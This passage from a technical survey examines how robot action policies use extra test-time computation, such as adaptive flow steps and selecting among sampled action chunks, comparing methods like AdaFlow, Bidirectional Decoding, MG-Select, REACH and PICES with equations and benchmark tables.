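Replanning helps by giving the policy a new image. A policy can also use more computation on the image it already has, by generating the action chunk in more steps or by generating several chunks and choosing one.

### More steps where the demonstrations vary

A flow policy that generates a chunk in a single step can only output the mean of the demonstrated actions. At $s = 0$ the noise carries no information about the action, so the best velocity points from the noise to that mean, and one full step reaches it. In the obstacle example, the robot would then hit the obstacle. If the demonstrators always did the same thing, the mean is the right action and further steps add nothing.

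Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaFlow*, use this to vary the number of steps. They add an output to the policy that predicts $\sigma^2$, the variance of the direction $x_1 - x_0$ among all the noise–action pairs that could have produced the current blend. They prove that a step of size $\delta$ introduces a squared error of at most $\delta^2\sigma^2$ on average. To keep the error of each step near a tolerance $\eta$, the policy sets

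$$\delta = \min\big(1 - s,\; \max(\delta_{\min},\; \eta/\sigma)\big).$$

With $\eta = 0.75$ and a starting noise of 0.50, the obstacle path begins with $\sigma = 3$ and a step of 0.25, followed by a step of 0.21. After these two steps, the right-hand action has almost all the weight and $\sigma$ has fallen to about 0.5, so the policy covers the remaining distance in one step and finishes at 2.99. With only one possible action, $\sigma$ is 0 and the whole path takes one step.

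On six LIBERO kitchen tasks, AdaFlow succeeded 91 percent of the time with an average of 1.27 network evaluations per chunk. A diffusion policy succeeded 88 percent of the time with 20 evaluations and 38 percent with two. An average so close to 1 means that the demonstrated actions hardly varied in most states, which fits Datres and colleagues' finding that standard benchmarks contain little multimodality.

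The predicted variance is aleatoric, so it may be low in an unfamiliar scene, and the policy may produce a wrong action in one step. DUAC later used essentially the same variance to choose execution horizons, without adding an output to the policy.

### What choosing among samples requires

Drawing several chunks and keeping one can help only if at least one of them is good and the score recognizes it. Suppose each of $N$ chunks is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the score picks a good chunk with probability $r$ whenever there is one. The robot then executes a good chunk with probability

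$$r\,\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big).$$

With $p = 0.5$ and four independent samples, a perfect score would raise the chance of choosing a good action from 50 to 94 percent. But if the policy always succeeds in half of the scenes and always fails in the rest, the four samples are good or bad together, and no score can improve on 50 percent.

Some evidence suggests that a set of samples often includes a good one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, generated chunks for recorded robot data and picked the one closest to the recording. With four samples, the best chunk's error over eight actions was 0.180, lower than the 0.190 for a single sample's first action alone. A deployed robot has no such recording, so the team also picked chunks using its own score. With this score and three samples, the error stayed below that of a single sample's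 first two actions for an average of 3.3 actions.

### Agreement with the previous plan

A policy that replans at every step may keep switching between two good routes. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, sample 16 chunks at every step and favor the one closest to the plan chosen a step earlier:

$$L_B = \sum_{\tau} \rho^\tau \big\lVert a^{\text{new}}_{t+\tau} - a^{\text{old}}_{t+\tau} \big\rVert,$$

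where $\rho$ gives less weight to later actions. If the policy goes left or right equally often, a single new sample has an even chance of continuing on the same side, while 16 samples almost certainly include one that does.

Agreement alone would also preserve a bad plan, so a second term favors chunks that are close to the policy's other samples and far from samples drawn from a weaker checkpoint saved early in training.

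Averaged over seven simulated tasks, the method raised success by 32 percent relative to executing the first action of a single random chunk. The choice of baseline matters a lot here. The table shows success rates on PushT for VQ-BeT, a Transformer policy, as Liu and colleagues added noise to its actions:

| Execution | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk, no replanning within it | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
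| Selected chunk, no replanning within it | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| One chunk, replanning every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Selected chunk, replanning every step | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without noise, executing each chunk in full without selection scored almost 10 points higher than replanning and selecting a chunk at every step. Selection recovered only part of the performance lost to constant replanning. It helped more when the robot had to react. On a real arm picking up a moving cup, selection succeeded twice as often as the alternatives, in 20 attempts per method. Sampling 16 chunks took 25.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 13.2 for one. Sampling 32 instead of 16 improved success by only 0.2 points.

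### Familiar actions and confident ones

*ReDiffuser* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) samples decisions from a diffusion model and chooses among them by familiarity, which it scores with a confidence function trained by random network distillation. It also uses this function to decide how far ahead to plan. It outperformed earlier methods on standard offline reinforcement learning datasets, which is a different setting from training a camera-based policy by behavior cloning. Scoring the candidates should take little computation compared with generating them. *Curiosity-Diffuser* (2025) uses the same kind of score to steer generation toward familiar trajectories. Both methods may favor a familiar action even when the scene requires a different one.

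A policy's own confidence is another possible score. For VLAs that generate actions as tokens, the obvious choice is the sample with the highest probability. But Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that fine-tuned VLAs memorize their demonstrations, so the probabilities are too concentrated to tell the samples apart. Their method, MG-Select, compares the token probabilities $P_i$ with probabilities $Q_i$ from the same model when the instruction, the robot's state or both are hidden:

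$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{KL}(Q_i \,\|\, P_i).$$

The method executes the sample with the highest $C$, which is high when the hidden information makes the model's predictions much more confident. For example, if the model splits evenly between two tokens without the instruction and 90–10 with it, that token position contributes 0.51. If the split with the instruction is only 60–40, it contributes 0.02.

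Ordinary VLAs never see masked inputs in training, so Jang and colleagues also fine-tune the model with some inputs hidden. On RoboCasa, with 100 demonstrations per task, the success rates for π0-FAST were:

| Fine-tuning | Action executed | Pick-and-place tasks | All 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most probable token each time | 17.0% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | MG-Select, four samples | 22.6% | 43.7% |
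| With masking | Most probable token each time | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| With masking | One random sample | 27.6% | 43.8% |
| With masking | Most likely of four samples | 30.5% | 46.8% |
| With masking | MG-Select, four samples | 31.0% | 48.1% |

Most of the gain on pick-and-place tasks came from the new fine-tuning. Selection contributed more across all 24 tasks, but selecting by plain likelihood provided most of that benefit. Using 8 to 32 samples did worse than using four.

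The results on SimplerEnv are another reason to doubt the score. The first token's contribution is the same for every sample, since no earlier tokens distinguish them, so a version of MG-Select that uses only this token should choose arbitrarily. On RoboCasa, this version succeeded 44.1 percent of the time, about the same as one random sample. On SimplerEnv's four WidowX tasks, however, it reached 52.1 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for the standard version and 46.9 percent for the original model. Choosing among samples therefore probably contributes little to the improvement on that benchmark.

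The results are also somewhat optimistic because the team searched up to 210 combinations of settings on each benchmark and reported the best. On a real arm, success with unfamiliar objects rose from 53.1 to 71.9 percent without new fine-tuning, but each method was tested on only 32 attempts. In simple tasks such as turning on a stove, sampling sometimes made the gripper miss where the unmodified policy would have succeeded.

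MG-Select takes 1.43 times as long per plan as the original model. Choosing actions with RoboMonkey's separate verifier, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, takes 1.94 times as long and gives almost the same success rate on the WidowX tasks, 50.7 percent.

### Resampling after a detected error

Sampling again may repeat the mistake, so *CCDP* (2025) steers new samples away from actions that have already failed. *REACH* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar when a detector raises an alarm. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. A large rebuilding error suggests that the input is unfamiliar, and conformal prediction sets the error threshold for an alarm. After an alarm, the robot retreats, and *REACH* uses the robot's recent actions as a negative prompt, an input that pushes the diffusion policy away from similar behavior.

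The supplement, *Explicit Recovery Behavior for Diffusion Policies*, reports that success on a real robot rose from 23 to 35 percent for opening a drawer and from 28 to 38 percent for folding clothes. Without the detector, the rates were 26 and 31 percent. Computing time per step hardly changed, but the robot made about three times as many attempts at difficult moments, so some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from better actions. On robomimic's Transport task, the success rate rose from 68 percent with the original policy to 69 or 70 percent with the steering strength set to zero, and to at most 75 percent with steering.

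Ke and colleagues assume that the policy's distribution contains an optimal action and that the robot can undo its errors. The second assumption fails when retreating can't reverse the error, as when the robot breaks a glass.

### Choosing a chunk and its length together

PICES, the method of Lee and colleagues, looks for a chunk that the robot can safely follow for longer. It draws three noise samples, makes a slightly altered copy of each, and generates all six chunks in one batch. An action's sensitivity is the squared difference between its two versions, divided by the squared size of the noise change. In the obstacle example, noise of 0.05 is close to the boundary between left and right, so sensitivity is high because a small change can flip the action. Noise of 1.5 is far from the boundary and gives a stable action.

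PICES averages the sensitivity over the first $W$ actions and rejects chunks above the median. Each remaining chunk gets an execution horizon that ends just before the first later action whose sensitivity exceeds the chunk's own average. The robot executes the chunk with the longest horizon. With $W = 2$, the calculation might look like this:

| Chunk | Sensitivity of actions 1 to 6 | Average of first two | Horizon |
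|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | Rejected |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |

The robot executes four actions of chunk B.

Small batches add little delay because the hardware spends most of its time moving the network's weights through memory, and all the chunks use the same weights. On a Jetson Orin, an onboard computer for robots, producing a plan took 243 milliseconds with PICES and 210 without it.

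On six simulated tasks with GR00T N1.7, PICES succeeded 68.7 percent of the time and averaged 18.6 plans per successful rollout. A fixed horizon of one action gave 68.5 percent with 46.8 plans, and a horizon of two gave 68.3 percent with 26.6. PICES therefore reduced total computing time by a factor of 2.2 compared with the one-action horizon, but only about 1.2 compared with the two-action horizon. On a real arm, it succeeded in 93.5 percent of attempts, against 90.7 percent for the best fixed horizon, and needed a third fewer plans.

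Adding candidates hardly affected PICES's success rate, which was 67.3 percent with one chunk and its altered copy, leaving no choice to make, and 69.0 percent with nine candidates. The extra candidates mainly allowed longer horizons, and on the Orin, nine took more total computing time than three. A stable chunk can also be wrong, as may have happened when the VLA turned on the wrong burner.

### When the candidates share an error

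Li and colleagues, whose disagreement score from reworded instructions gave a weak early warning of failure, also used the rewordings to choose actions. Each time it plans, the policy generates an action chunk for the original instruction and for each of three paraphrases. The robot then executes the medoid, the chunk with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike an average, the medoid is always a chunk the policy proposed.

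This consensus never reliably improved on the original instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT, it made no significant difference on LIBERO-Spatial, with or without the extra mug, and lowered success by 4.0 points on LIBERO-Goal. The four queries took 2.98 times as long as one, even in a batch. The original OpenVLA did much worse on LIBERO-Spatial, over 250 rollouts per method:

| Action executed | Success |
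|---|---|
| From the original instruction | 85.6% |
| From one paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Medoid of the original and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Most confident of three paraphrases | 57.6% |
| Medoid of four samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% |
| Medoid of four samples from the original | 86.4% |

OpenVLA's fine-tuning used a single wording for each task, so every paraphrase is a worse instruction than the original. If paraphrase $k$ produces the action $a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is correct, $b_k$ is a systematic error and $\varepsilon_k$ is independent random noise, then the average of $K$ actions has an expected squared error of

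$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert^2.$$

Suppose every paraphrase shifts the gripper 2 centimetres to the left and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. One action then has an expected squared error of 4 + 4 = 8 square centimetres. Averaging four actions lowers it to 4 + 1 = 5, and averaging more can't lower it below 4. Using the medoid doesn't remove the shift either, because the medoid is one of the same shifted actions.

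The experiment shows both ways that selection can fail. With only paraphrases, good candidates were too rare, and even the best selection rule stayed 28 points below the original instruction. When the original was included, a good candidate was usually available, but selecting the medoid picked it in only 28 percent of plans, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. Selecting by the policy's own confidence picked it in 37 percent.

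Fine-tuning the policy on reworded instructions worked. After about an hour of this training, using a paraphrase raised success by 2.0 points instead of lowering it by 38.0. After the same fine-tuning with the original wording, a paraphrase still lowered success by 32.0 points.
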